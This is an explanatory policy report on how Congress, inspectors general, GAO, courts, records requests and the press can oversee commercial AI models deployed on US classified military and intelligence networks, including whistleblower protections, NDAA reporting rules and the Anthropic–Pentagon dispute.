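An employee with a classified concern about an intelligence agency can report it to Congress under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The concern must be "urgent". Under the law, urgent concerns include a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity and a false statement to Congress, but not a disagreement over policy. The employee takes the concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If so, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If not, the employee can still approach the committees after telling the inspector general and following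 instructions on how to protect the secrets.

The process can take far longer than three weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that a May 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had stalled for months while officials argued over how to share such a highly classified complaint. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless.

The 1998 law also covers employees of contractors, so a cleared engineer who supported a model at the NSA and saw it search Americans' messages without authority could use this route. An engineer embedded with a military command who found a fault in a logistics or targeting tool would more likely go to the Pentagon inspector general's hotline, because the fault isn't necessarily part of an intelligence activity.

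Whether that engineer could do so without losing a job depends partly on what the report is about. Federal law protects employees of Pentagon contractors and subcontractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a few other recipients. Protected reports include those about gross mismanagement of a contract, a violation of law related to one, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A model that often misreads dates might count as such a danger if its answers help choose targets, but probably not if it only drafts memos.

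This law does not cover disclosures about the intelligence agencies' activities. Another statute forbids reprisals against employees of those agencies' contractors, but it leaves enforcement to the president. An engineer fired for reporting a problem at the NSA would therefore have a weaker claim than one fired for reporting the same problem at an army headquarters.

On May 21, 2026, the Senate voted to close much of that gap. The bill, as reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), would remove the exclusion and name the intelligence agencies in its definition of who is protected. It would also protect contractors' employees who refuse an order to break a law related to a contract, and bar officials from asking a contractor to punish a whistleblower. After an inspector general's report, the agency head could propose discipline for officials who did so.

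The House took up an amended version on November 30 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026). Members of both parties spoke for it, and it seemed to pass on a voice vote. Representative Glenn Grothman, who had moved the bill, then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the decision (Bureaucracy Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026). If the House passes the amended text, the Senate must agree to it before the current Congress ends in early January.

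A second bill concerns AI companies specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which went to a Senate committee in May 2025. Its main advance is that workers wouldn't need to identify a broken law to be protected. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that it would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to national security, public health or public safety. This matters because many of the risks that worry AI developers' employees involve no broken law, and most laws that protect private-sector whistleblowers cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing.

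In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, this time covering contractors as well as employees. As of August, Congress had passed neither version.

Other changes could make people more reluctant to speak up. In September 2025 Hegseth announced an end to anonymous complaints in the department's inspector general system, although the 1978 act still generally bars an inspector general from naming an employee who complains. A year later the administration was considering much wider use of nondisclosure agreements for federal staff, according to *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026). Such agreements are supposed to state that they don't override whistleblower rights. NGA added that statement to all its current agreements after its inspector general reviewed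 them in 2024.

Under an executive order of November 20, 2026, contractors must tell the White House when Congress asks them for information and follow its instructions on what to withhold, or risk losing their contracts. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar who considers the order clearly unconstitutional. She also points out that whistleblower law protects people who disclose misconduct to Congress, but doesn't protect a company from losing its contracts for answering a congressional request. An engineer at an AI company might therefore have more legal protection for describing a fault to Congress than the company would.

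Protection against retaliation doesn't change who may receive classified information. An engineer who found a dangerous fault on a secret network could report the details to an inspector general, but still couldn't share them with uncleared colleagues who train the model.

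## What can Congress and its auditors see?

Inspectors general can recommend changes to a classified AI system, but Congress can require them by withholding funding, attaching conditions to it, or passing a law. Most internal checks on classified AI therefore end with a report to a congressional committee. The report's effect depends largely on which members receive it and whether anyone can help them understand it.

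### Who may be told

The House and the Senate each have an armed services committee that oversees the Pentagon, an intelligence committee that oversees the spy agencies, and an appropriations committee that funds both. By law, the president must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Both intelligence committees are small, and the Senate's has 17 voting members.

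Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because their office entitles them to receive classified information. In practice they also need a reason tied to their work, so an agency may brief only the relevant committee. But the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) notes that any senator may review the bill's classified annex, subject to the committee's rules.

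Understanding such a document can be harder than getting to see it. Aides need clearances, and most aides with access to the most sensitive intelligence work for committees rather than individual members. Since 2021, each senator has been allowed one personal aide with that access. The House has traditionally not allowed it for aides in members' personal offices, partly for fear of leaks. A representative outside the committees who obtained a classified test report on Claude Gov would probably have to interpret it alone.

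Some programs don't fit within one committee's jurisdiction. Different laws govern military operations and intelligence work, and the most sensitive programs under each have their own access lists. The Senate Intelligence Committee complains that barriers between the two kinds of program "impede oversight" of space activities, and it has relied partly on one-time permission to see certain military programs. Maven could raise the same problem, since an intelligence agency runs part of it and military commands use it to choose targets.

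Some secrets are shared with only a few members of Congress. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees about any covert action, in which the United States hides its role. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", which consists of both parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The defense secretary can also limit reports on certain Pentagon programs to the senior members of the defense committees. Members who receive these notices generally can't discuss them with colleagues or most staff. The notices describe operations and programs, and no public rule requires them to mention that a language model was used in the planning.

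### What the 2026 laws require

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year. The one for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, has nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026). Several of them require the Pentagon to give Congress information by a set date.

| Section | What Congress receives | Deadline |
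|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Notice of each waiver of the autonomous weapons directive | 30 days after the waiver |
| 1513 | Update on security standards for AI contractors | June 16, 2026 |
| 1533 | Briefings on a framework for assessing AI models | 30 days after each major milestone |
| 1534 | Briefing on isolated test environments for AI | August 1, 2026 |
| 1535 | Report on preparing for much more advanced AI | January 31, 2027 |

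The waiver notice is the most specific. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 lets officials skip the usual senior review of an autonomous weapon when there is an urgent military need. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, requires the secretary to explain each waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Earlier defense acts require yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029 and a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The rewrite that the White House ordered in June should trigger a briefing.

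None of this helps much with language models. The directive probably doesn't cover a model that suggests targets to an officer, so the Pentagon can use one without a waiver and the committees receive no notice.

Section 1533 is a better fit because it covers AI models in general. A Pentagon team must write a standard method for assessing them by June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The second deadline is more than two years after GenAI.mil opened, and the department will probably have replaced its current models several times by then. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but a model serving 60 targeting specialists on a top-secret network would not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

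Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, suggests that the framework could place less weight on safety than the law's wording implies, because the Pentagon's own AI strategy accepts more risk than Congress seemed to want.

Some deadlines are also hard to check from outside. The department had until April 1 to set up the committee that will write the report on advanced AI, but as of June 30 nothing public showed whether it had. Senator Jim Banks asked the department in March to brief his staff on its plans. The law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own. It requires the committee to meet every three months, so there could be as few as three or four meetings before the report is due.

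For the spy agencies, the same law requires policies on testing AI and addresses the use of public models in classified environments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Each agency must also track how safe, effective and lawful its AI systems are, as Kraus explains. If the agencies comply, there will be records that the intelligence committees can request.

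### The bills for 2027

The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 would go much further. The director of national intelligence would have to review how the agencies use AI in choosing targets for lethal strikes, report the results to the intelligence committees and issue policies to reduce the risks. Anything an AI system produced for such targeting would need a label. The bill would also require research into whether the agencies' AI could contribute to an unintended escalation. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from the office of Senator Mark Kelly, credits Kelly, a committee member, with measures on AI in potentially lethal decisions.

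The most useful provision is probably the one that would require recurring reports on any novel use of AI before the agencies deploy it, because almost everything else Congress receives arrives after deployment. But someone must decide which uses are novel, and an agency could reasonably argue that replacing Claude with ChatGPT on an existing platform is not a novel use.

The Senate committee approved the bill 14 to 3 in May. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), the House counterpart approved its own version in a closed meeting on July 20, and that version would give the intelligence community's inspector general new powers.

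The 2027 defense bills could also make it easier for Congress to learn about failures. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate version would create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It might include, for example, a misread date that a colleague caught before a strike. The House Armed Services Committee lists its bill's program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities under cybersecurity, so that program may focus on attacks.

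The Senate bill would put the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of checking that autonomous systems work as expected in realistic conditions. The office's staff was cut in 2025, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's bill had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

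### Six identical letters

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic shows how little Congress can learn from a required notice. Before the defense secretary can exclude a company as a supply chain risk under Section 3252, the secretary must conclude in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also notify the relevant congressional committees and explain in the notice which alternatives the department considered and why they wouldn't work.

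Secretary Hegseth sent six identical letters to the committees. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, none discussed alternatives, and nothing else in the government's record showed that the department had considered any. One obvious alternative was to use the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing powers to stop buying Claude. Another was to accept help with removing it, which Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered.

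The government conceded procedural errors but argued that they did no harm. Judge Rita Lin disagreed, writing that Congress's failure to ask for more information didn't show what it would have done with a proper briefing. That is a fair legal point, but as far as the court knew, no committee had asked. Anyone could have spotted the missing discussion by comparing a letter with the statute, without a clearance or any knowledge of AI. Getting a ruling on it took a lawsuit and nearly six months.

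### The senators' letter and the companies' briefings

Members can also ask questions that no law requires an agency to answer. On August 3, 2026, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials, including the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce. The senators asked nine questions about how the administration decides to restrict access to frontier models (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). Their letter followed the June export controls on Anthropic's models, which the government lifted after 18 days of private negotiation.

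The senators asked what standards and legal powers the administration relies on, which agencies judge a model's risk, and whether independent experts can take part in the classified benchmarking. They also asked how officials record changes they informally ask a developer to make, and whether a company can appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

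The letter concerned limits on commercial models, so even a full reply would reveal little about models already running on classified networks. It is unclear whether the administration replied. The testing framework that prompted several of the questions was still unpublished in September, after the deadline.

One of the signers was Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The head of the NSA had already briefed him on Anthropic's Mythos, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*. Either that briefing didn't cover the administration's standards, or he thought the public should hear the answers too.

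Developers sometimes inform Congress directly. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefings covered what the companies' newest models could do in cybersecurity and what that meant for critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had briefed several other committees the same week. In May, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to members of the Homeland Security Committee, some of whom asked whether the company's dispute with the Pentagon was affecting other agencies' use of AI.

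A demonstration like that can teach a legislator more than a written report, and the company can explain its model better than most officials can. But a company chooses what to demonstrate, and both firms had an interest in Congress taking their models seriously. Anthropic also can't see what Claude does inside the Pentagon's networks, so it can't report on it. Such meetings may become less candid because the executive order of November 20 requires contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests for information.

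### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. It has auditors with security clearances and broad access to the Pentagon's records, and it publishes most of its reports. It could, for example, check whether the Pentagon assessed its major AI systems by January 2028.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has much weaker access to the spy agencies than to most other agencies. It can sue most agencies that refuse it records, but not over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence tells the spy agencies to cooperate with GAO, but generally not to provide information for audits of core intelligence work, which includes collection operations and analytical techniques. An agency could plausibly argue that using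 a model to summarize intercepted phone calls is an analytical technique.

A request from an intelligence committee may help. In its August report, the Senate Intelligence Committee directed GAO to audit the intelligence agencies' support for vetting Chinese nationals who apply for student and research visas. The unclassified report does not order a GAO audit of the agencies' AI.

GAO's best-known reports on military AI concern management. In February 2022 it reported that the Pentagon had at least 685 AI projects as of April 2021. A month later it found that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified activities. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and hadn't clearly defined who belonged to its AI workforce. These reports were published before frontier models arrived on classified networks, and none measured how often a model was wrong.

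### Britain's committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. It oversees MI5, MI6, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and some other government intelligence work. Its members can see highly classified material, but a minister can withhold sensitive information, and the committee usually can't examine ongoing operations. If a model contributed to a mistake during an operation, the committee might have to wait until the operation ended to examine it. American committees have a stronger claim to prompt information and help decide the agencies' budgets.

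The British committee must report to Parliament every year. The prime minister can require it to remove damaging material first, but the published reports mark the deletions with asterisks, so readers at least know that something is missing.

### Are classified briefings enough?

People who trust closed oversight can point to what the American committees have done with it. Representative Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee (2026), says its members have a "heightened responsibility" because the agencies work out of public view. Committee members hear far more than any outsider and can act on it without revealing secrets. For example, the Senate's proposed rules on labeling AI in targeting are public, although the cases that may have prompted them are not.

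A member who loses an argument inside the committee has far fewer options. In May, Senator Ron Wyden filed two amendments to the classified annex about activities that worried him. Nothing public suggests that the activities involved AI. The chairman ruled that Wyden had missed the filing deadline, and the committee upheld the ruling 9 to 8. Wyden says he couldn't discuss the activities at the meeting, and that in more than 25 years on the committee he doesn't recall it refusing to consider any other annex amendment at all. He and Senator Martin Heinrich voted against the bill, but could tell the public only that they had "deep concerns". The Senate has a procedure for publishing secrets over a president's objection, but it starts with a vote of the same committee.

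AI makes the lack of outside advice a bigger problem. A legislator who hears that a model passed 3,000 tests without a failure may well find that more reassuring than a statistician would. Trained committee staff with clearances can question the tests, but they can't show the results to an independent researcher who lacks a clearance. The Senate Intelligence Committee suggests faster clearances or one-time access for leading AI companies and researchers, but only to share intelligence about foreign threats, not to have them check the agencies' own models.

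Closed briefings can work reasonably well for questions of law and policy, such as whether an agency may use AI to search Americans' messages, because members and their lawyers can judge the answer themselves. They work much less well for judging whether a model is reliable, because the answer can change with each new version and the official giving the briefing often works for the agency that chose the model.

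## What can the public learn from records requests, lawsuits and the press?

Members of Congress can ask for a classified briefing, but the public has to rely on documents that agencies release, evidence from court cases, leaks, and what the companies choose to publish. In 2026 the public learned a good deal from these sources about the contracts for AI on classified networks, but almost nothing about how well the models work there.

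### The records lawsuit

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and the requester can sue if the agency misses the deadline or withholds too much. The Intercept sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and received more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

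The Pentagon had volunteered far less when its AI office announced the contracts (CDAO, 2025). The announcement named the four companies, gave the $200 million ceiling for each, and referred in general terms to "agentic AI workflows". The contract papers revealed a two-way exchange in which the companies learn about military missions and the Pentagon learns about coming models. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the two sides work together.

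The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", so that their next models wouldn't surprise the department. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and she wants independent assessment instead. But a developer knows about a coming model long before anyone outside can test it, so the Pentagon should still ask for its forecasts. The conflict becomes serious if the department relies on those forecasts alone.

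The released papers have large gaps. Many pages are heavily redacted, and as of September only OpenAI's papers included a contract for classified networks. Five of the eight companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May aren't party to any of the released contracts.

Even a released document can mislead. During the dispute over whether the "minimal refusal rates" document was a draft, Pentagon official Trevor Tiedeman told Biddle there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the signed contract. If so, the department released an unsigned contract in response to a request for signed ones, and apparently didn't notice until a reporter called OpenAI.

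Other requesters have received less. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* describes a request to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which had paid more than $100,000 to a company that provides generative AI to other parts of the military. The laboratory sent page after page that was completely blacked out. The ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) sought records on how the NSA uses AI and how this affects Americans' rights. More than a year later, Mealey's *Parties* (2025) reported that the parties in two lawsuits over AI at the Pentagon and the NSA, probably including the ACLU's, were still negotiating over the requests or had only begun to exchange documents.

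One pending lawsuit concerns the use of AI rather than contracts for it. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) announces the suit for The War Horse, a nonprofit newsroom that wants to know how senior defense officials use generative AI and whether they have typed secrets into it. The newsroom may wait a long time for an answer. Valdez (2026) reports in *The Intercept Sues U.S. Military Over Iran Casualty Tally and Blacklist* that the government stopped responding to The Intercept's requests about casualties and costs in the Iran war.

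### What agencies may withhold

The first of FOIA's nine exemptions lets agencies withhold properly classified information. A judge can read the disputed documents in private but will usually accept an agency's sworn explanation of the harm release would do. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. The CIA made this reply famous in the 1970s, when a reporter asked about the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. An intelligence agency could give the same reply to a request for its tests of Claude.

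Another exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A company usually had to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm until 2019, when the Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Information now qualifies if the company customarily keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too. An AI developer can claim this for its prices, its training methods and many of its safety tests. The Pentagon could therefore withhold a developer's test results as commercial secrets even if the model ran on an unclassified network.

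Agencies can also withhold records that other statutes protect. One such statute, reproduced on govinfo as *Authority to withhold from public disclosure certain technical data*, lets the secretary of defense withhold technical data with a military application if exporting it lawfully would require a license. Technical papers on a model tuned for military work might well qualify even if they are unclassified.

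The type of contract also affects how much the public can learn. The 2025 prototype deals are "other transaction agreements", which don't have to follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules. A standard contract consists largely of clauses whose wording the government publishes, so a reader who sees only a clause's number can look it up. In an other transaction agreement, the two sides can start with a "blank sheet of paper", as GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) puts it, so a reader can't reconstruct a blacked-out section from public rules.

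In the statute reproduced in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, Congress also exempted companies' proposals, and business plans and technical information they submit in confidence, from FOIA for five years after the department receives them. The text concerns research agreements, but the Pentagon's power to make prototype agreements comes from the same section, so the exemption very probably covers these prototype agreements too. If so, whatever the four companies submitted before July 2025 will stay protected until about mid-2030, long after the models have become obsolete.

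The agreements are not on the protected list. FOIA still applies to them, according to training slides from the Public Contracting Institute, so The Intercept was able to obtain them. The list also omits tests run by government staff, although the department may classify those.

The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the secretary made them the default for many software purchases. GAO acknowledges that their flexibility may attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work, which plausibly includes some AI developers. But it has also found that the agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

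### What came out because Anthropic sued

Much of what the public knows about Claude on classified networks, including Anthropic's inability to see or stop it, comes from the company's lawsuit in California. Anthropic had to show that it couldn't sabotage a deployed model, so its executives swore to technical details that it had had little reason to publish before. The government had to file the record behind its decision, including three months of emails in which Dario Amodei and Emil Michael traded draft contract language.

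Most of this would probably have stayed private if the two men had reached the deal that Michael called "very close" in March. OpenAI, Google and xAI have not broken publicly with the Pentagon in this way, and there is no comparable sworn account of their classified deployments.

The government's record contained less new information than its length suggests. Judging by the page numbers that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites, about 150 pages were already public. They consisted of an essay by Amodei, an interview he gave to the New York Times, and press coverage.

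### Why the people affected seldom reach court

To sue in federal court, people need standing, which means they must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. Anthropic had no trouble showing that the government had harmed it, since President Trump announced the ban on social media. People harmed by a secret use of AI may never find out about it, which would leave them unable to show standing.

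In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, the NSA surveillance law. The Supreme Court rejected the case five to four because the groups couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to do so soon. Someone challenging the NSA's use of a language model would face an even harder task, because they would have to show both that the agency had collected their messages and that a model had processed them.

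A plaintiff who gets past standing may still face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger, sometimes without reading the evidence. If the case can't continue without the secret evidence, the judge dismisses it. In 2021 an appeals court found that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had enough evidence of standing to continue its challenge to NSA surveillance, but the court ended the case because of the privilege.

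The state secrets privilege can hide mistakes as well as secrets. The Supreme Court set out its modern form in 1953, in a lawsuit by the widows of three civilians who died in a bomber crash. The court let the Air Force withhold the accident report without any judge reading it. When the families obtained the report about half a century later, they found evidence of poor maintenance and very little about the secret equipment on board. The courts still declined to reopen the case.

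Foreign victims of a strike may know exactly what happened and still lose in an American court. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government had linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied any link and sued. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because it wouldn't second-guess a president's decision to attack. If families from the school in Minab sued, a court would probably dismiss their case for the same reason, whatever part AI played in the strike.

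### Leaks, protests and company statements

Leaks to the press mostly concern contract terms and negotiations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the wording that OpenAI and the Pentagon had added on surveillance. The next month, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cited a source who confirmed that Google had accepted "all lawful use". Google's contract was reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google signed at 4 p.m. on a Monday, but the public did not learn what the contract forbids.

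The law helps explain this pattern, because an official who describes an unclassified contract clause may lose a job, while one who describes a model's error in a secret targeting brief may go to prison. Leakers also have motives. The press published anonymous accounts of the talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon before the talks had ended, and both Michael and Amodei complained in their emails about the "noise".

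Employees' protests tend to reveal that a deal exists and that some of the staff dislike it. In 2018, Google employees' opposition to Project Maven, which then used AI to analyze drone footage, made a little-known contract publicly controversial, and Google gave up the contract. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) suggests that AI companies may still fear such revolts. Google's researchers protested again in April 2026, but this time the company signed the deal. Most of those employees had no clearance and couldn't have known how the military would use Gemini.

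Companies' publications are most useful for the promises they contain. OpenAI claimed that its contract had "better guarantees and more responsible safeguards" than earlier agreements, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense*. Outsiders couldn't compare the full contracts, but they could check the promises against public law. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology noted in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that agencies may lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers. OpenAI and the Pentagon added language that week that covers purchased data, so critics can find a real weakness from a partial disclosure.

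AI companies also publish regular transparency reports, which typically count banned accounts and government demands for user data. Anthropic's figures would be the same no matter how people used Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### A record of disputes

Contracts are often unclassified, and disputes produce court filings and leaks. A model that works well on a secret network, or makes small mistakes there every day, produces neither. The public record therefore contains many arguments about what the Pentagon may do with AI but almost nothing about how well the AI performs. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* criticizes the lack of even the most basic information about which systems the Pentagon is adopting and how effective and safe they are.

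The public evidence on performance is mostly opinion. Three days before moving to ban Claude, Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that it had "exquisite capabilities", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Michael later said users preferred ChatGPT. Anthropic said its government customers had given only positive feedback. All three had a stake in the dispute, and none gave an error rate.

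More leaks about failures wouldn't show how often a model fails. If ten serious errors became public in a year, that would be one in a thousand for a model that had answered 10,000 questions, but one in a million for a model that had answered 10 million. Without the number of uses, or an estimate of unreported errors, readers can't tell a dangerous model from a very good one.

The record also distorts comparisons between companies. Anthropic's government model is the best documented because Anthropic fought the government in court. Because readers know less about Grok, they could easily conclude that Claude carries more risks.

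### The case for withholding operational detail

The government has good reasons to keep much of this secret. Prompts reveal what an agency is looking for, and an answer may repeat intelligence from a source who could be killed if identified. Government lawyers also argue in records cases that an adversary can piece together a secret from facts that look harmless separately.

That argument is stronger for commercial AI because a foreign intelligence service can often buy a subscription to the public version of an American model and practice against it, which it can't do with a spy satellite. If it knew which model an agency used to sort reports, it could test thousands of false ones and see which passed as genuine. The government version might respond differently to some of them, but probably not to all. So even a model's name and version can be worth protecting, although the Pentagon disclosed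 some of that information when it announced its suppliers.

These reasons apply much less to the rules for oversight. Parts of the blacked-out "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's contract may deserve secrecy, such as details that would help a spy decide which engineer to recruit. But an enemy probably wouldn't benefit from learning whether an OpenAI employee who finds a violation may report it to anyone outside the Pentagon.

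## Does classified access hide how capable AI has become?

The public sees so little of how AI performs on classified networks that people could easily imagine the government has much better AI there than anyone can buy. If it does, public debate about AI relies on an outdated idea of the capability frontier, which is the most that any existing model, public or secret, can do.

The suspicion that classified access hides AI's capabilities combines three claims: agencies have stronger models than any public one, they see new models before the public does, and their secret data, tools or tests reveal abilities that outsiders can't observe, even in a model outsiders can use. There is fairly good evidence against the first claim. Agencies do get early access, though usually for weeks, not years. The third claim is plausible but very hard to check.

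### Do agencies have stronger models?

The best-documented government version, Claude Gov, is an adaptation of a commercial model. According to the document Biddle described, the Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. A lower refusal rate can make a model more useful to a soldier without making it any more intelligent.

The government's behavior toward Anthropic is better evidence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Secretary Hegseth warned in February that the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. A department with a stronger model of its own would have had little reason to make that threat. Six months later, the government had banned Anthropic but was still discussing work with it on Mythos.

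Vincent reported that Emil Michael said in September that relying on one supplier had been a mistake. Michael said troops would have been worse off if that supplier "hadn't kept up with the frontier". This worry makes sense only if the Pentagon gets its best models from commercial developers. An official who knew of a secret model might say the same thing to protect it, but it is hard to believe that the department would start a damaging public fight to keep a model secret.

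To train a frontier model from scratch, an agency would need a very large data center, many advanced chips, and researchers whose departure the leading companies would notice. It could more easily pay a developer to train one on the developer's own chips. Outsiders might not notice this arrangement, and they would very probably miss fine-tuning, which takes far less computing power.

An agency can use a model the public has never heard of. The Pentagon had Claude Gov for three months before Anthropic announced it. But nothing Anthropic has said about Claude Gov suggests that it was a generation ahead of the company's public models.

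Some customers can also use abilities that the public can't. Anthropic sells a public model, Fable 5, whose filters detect cybersecurity work and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agency with the restricted version, Mythos 5, would have a model that scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack). However, Anthropic published results for both versions, so anyone can see roughly how large the difference is.

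### Who sees new models first?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated April 7, reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over earlier models. It is unclear which agencies had the model before that date. The Commerce Department's testers had an agreement with Anthropic for access to major models before release, so they may well have tried it.

The timing is better documented for GPT-5.6. Washenko (2026) reported on June 25 that OpenAI would initially release the model only to government-approved customers. The next day OpenAI opened a limited preview and said, in a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, that it had already "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government. The administration approved a broad launch by July 8, 12 days after the preview opened. Nobody has said how long before June 26 officials saw the model, or whether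 they could use it themselves or were only briefed.

President Trump's June executive order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before other partners get it. If the government used all 30 days and a 12-day partner preview followed, the government would have the model 42 days before the public. That is long enough to patch some important software, but the public would usually find out about the model within about three months.

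Outside evaluators can get early access too. On June 26, METR published a summary of its predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Updates*.

### How long do government users wait?

A few government testers may see a model early, but most officials have to wait until it passes security accreditation. On August 4, four weeks after the administration approved GPT-5.6 for everyone else, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies could use the model for unclassified work.

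The ChatGPT that OpenAI announced for GenAI.mil on February 9 took much longer to open. In June, OpenAI expected to open it in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It opened on August 31, after what Tucker (2026) describes in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* as months of security testing.

| Model or service | Counted from | Counted to | Lag |
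|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 for unclassified government work | Approval of broad launch, July 8, 2026 | August 4, 2026 | 27 days |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Announcement, February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | 203 days |
| GPT-4 on a top-secret cloud | Public release, March 2023 | May 2024 | About 14 months |

The technology was less than 203 days old, because OpenAI kept releasing models while the Pentagon tested the service. If the service opened with GPT-5.6, that model had been approved for public release only 54 days earlier.

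The GPT-4 figure is the only one for a classified network, and it is too old to be a good guide to 2026. It dates from when Microsoft was first bringing such a model to an isolated cloud for the intelligence agencies. Developers and agencies seldom announce when they put a particular model on a classified network. Michael mentioned "newer versions" of ChatGPT on Maven in September, but gave no version number or date.

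Outsiders also can't estimate the classified lag by adding time to the unclassified one, because the two routes go through different platforms and officials, and the classified route is sometimes faster. Claude was in use on classified systems in 2024 but wasn't authorized for the Pentagon's main unclassified levels until June 2025.

One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home equaled four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about missing features on GenAI.mil, so this is weak evidence that government models are behind. Classified platforms have different tools, and Maven's may be better for its specialized work.

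### What could secret tests and data reveal?

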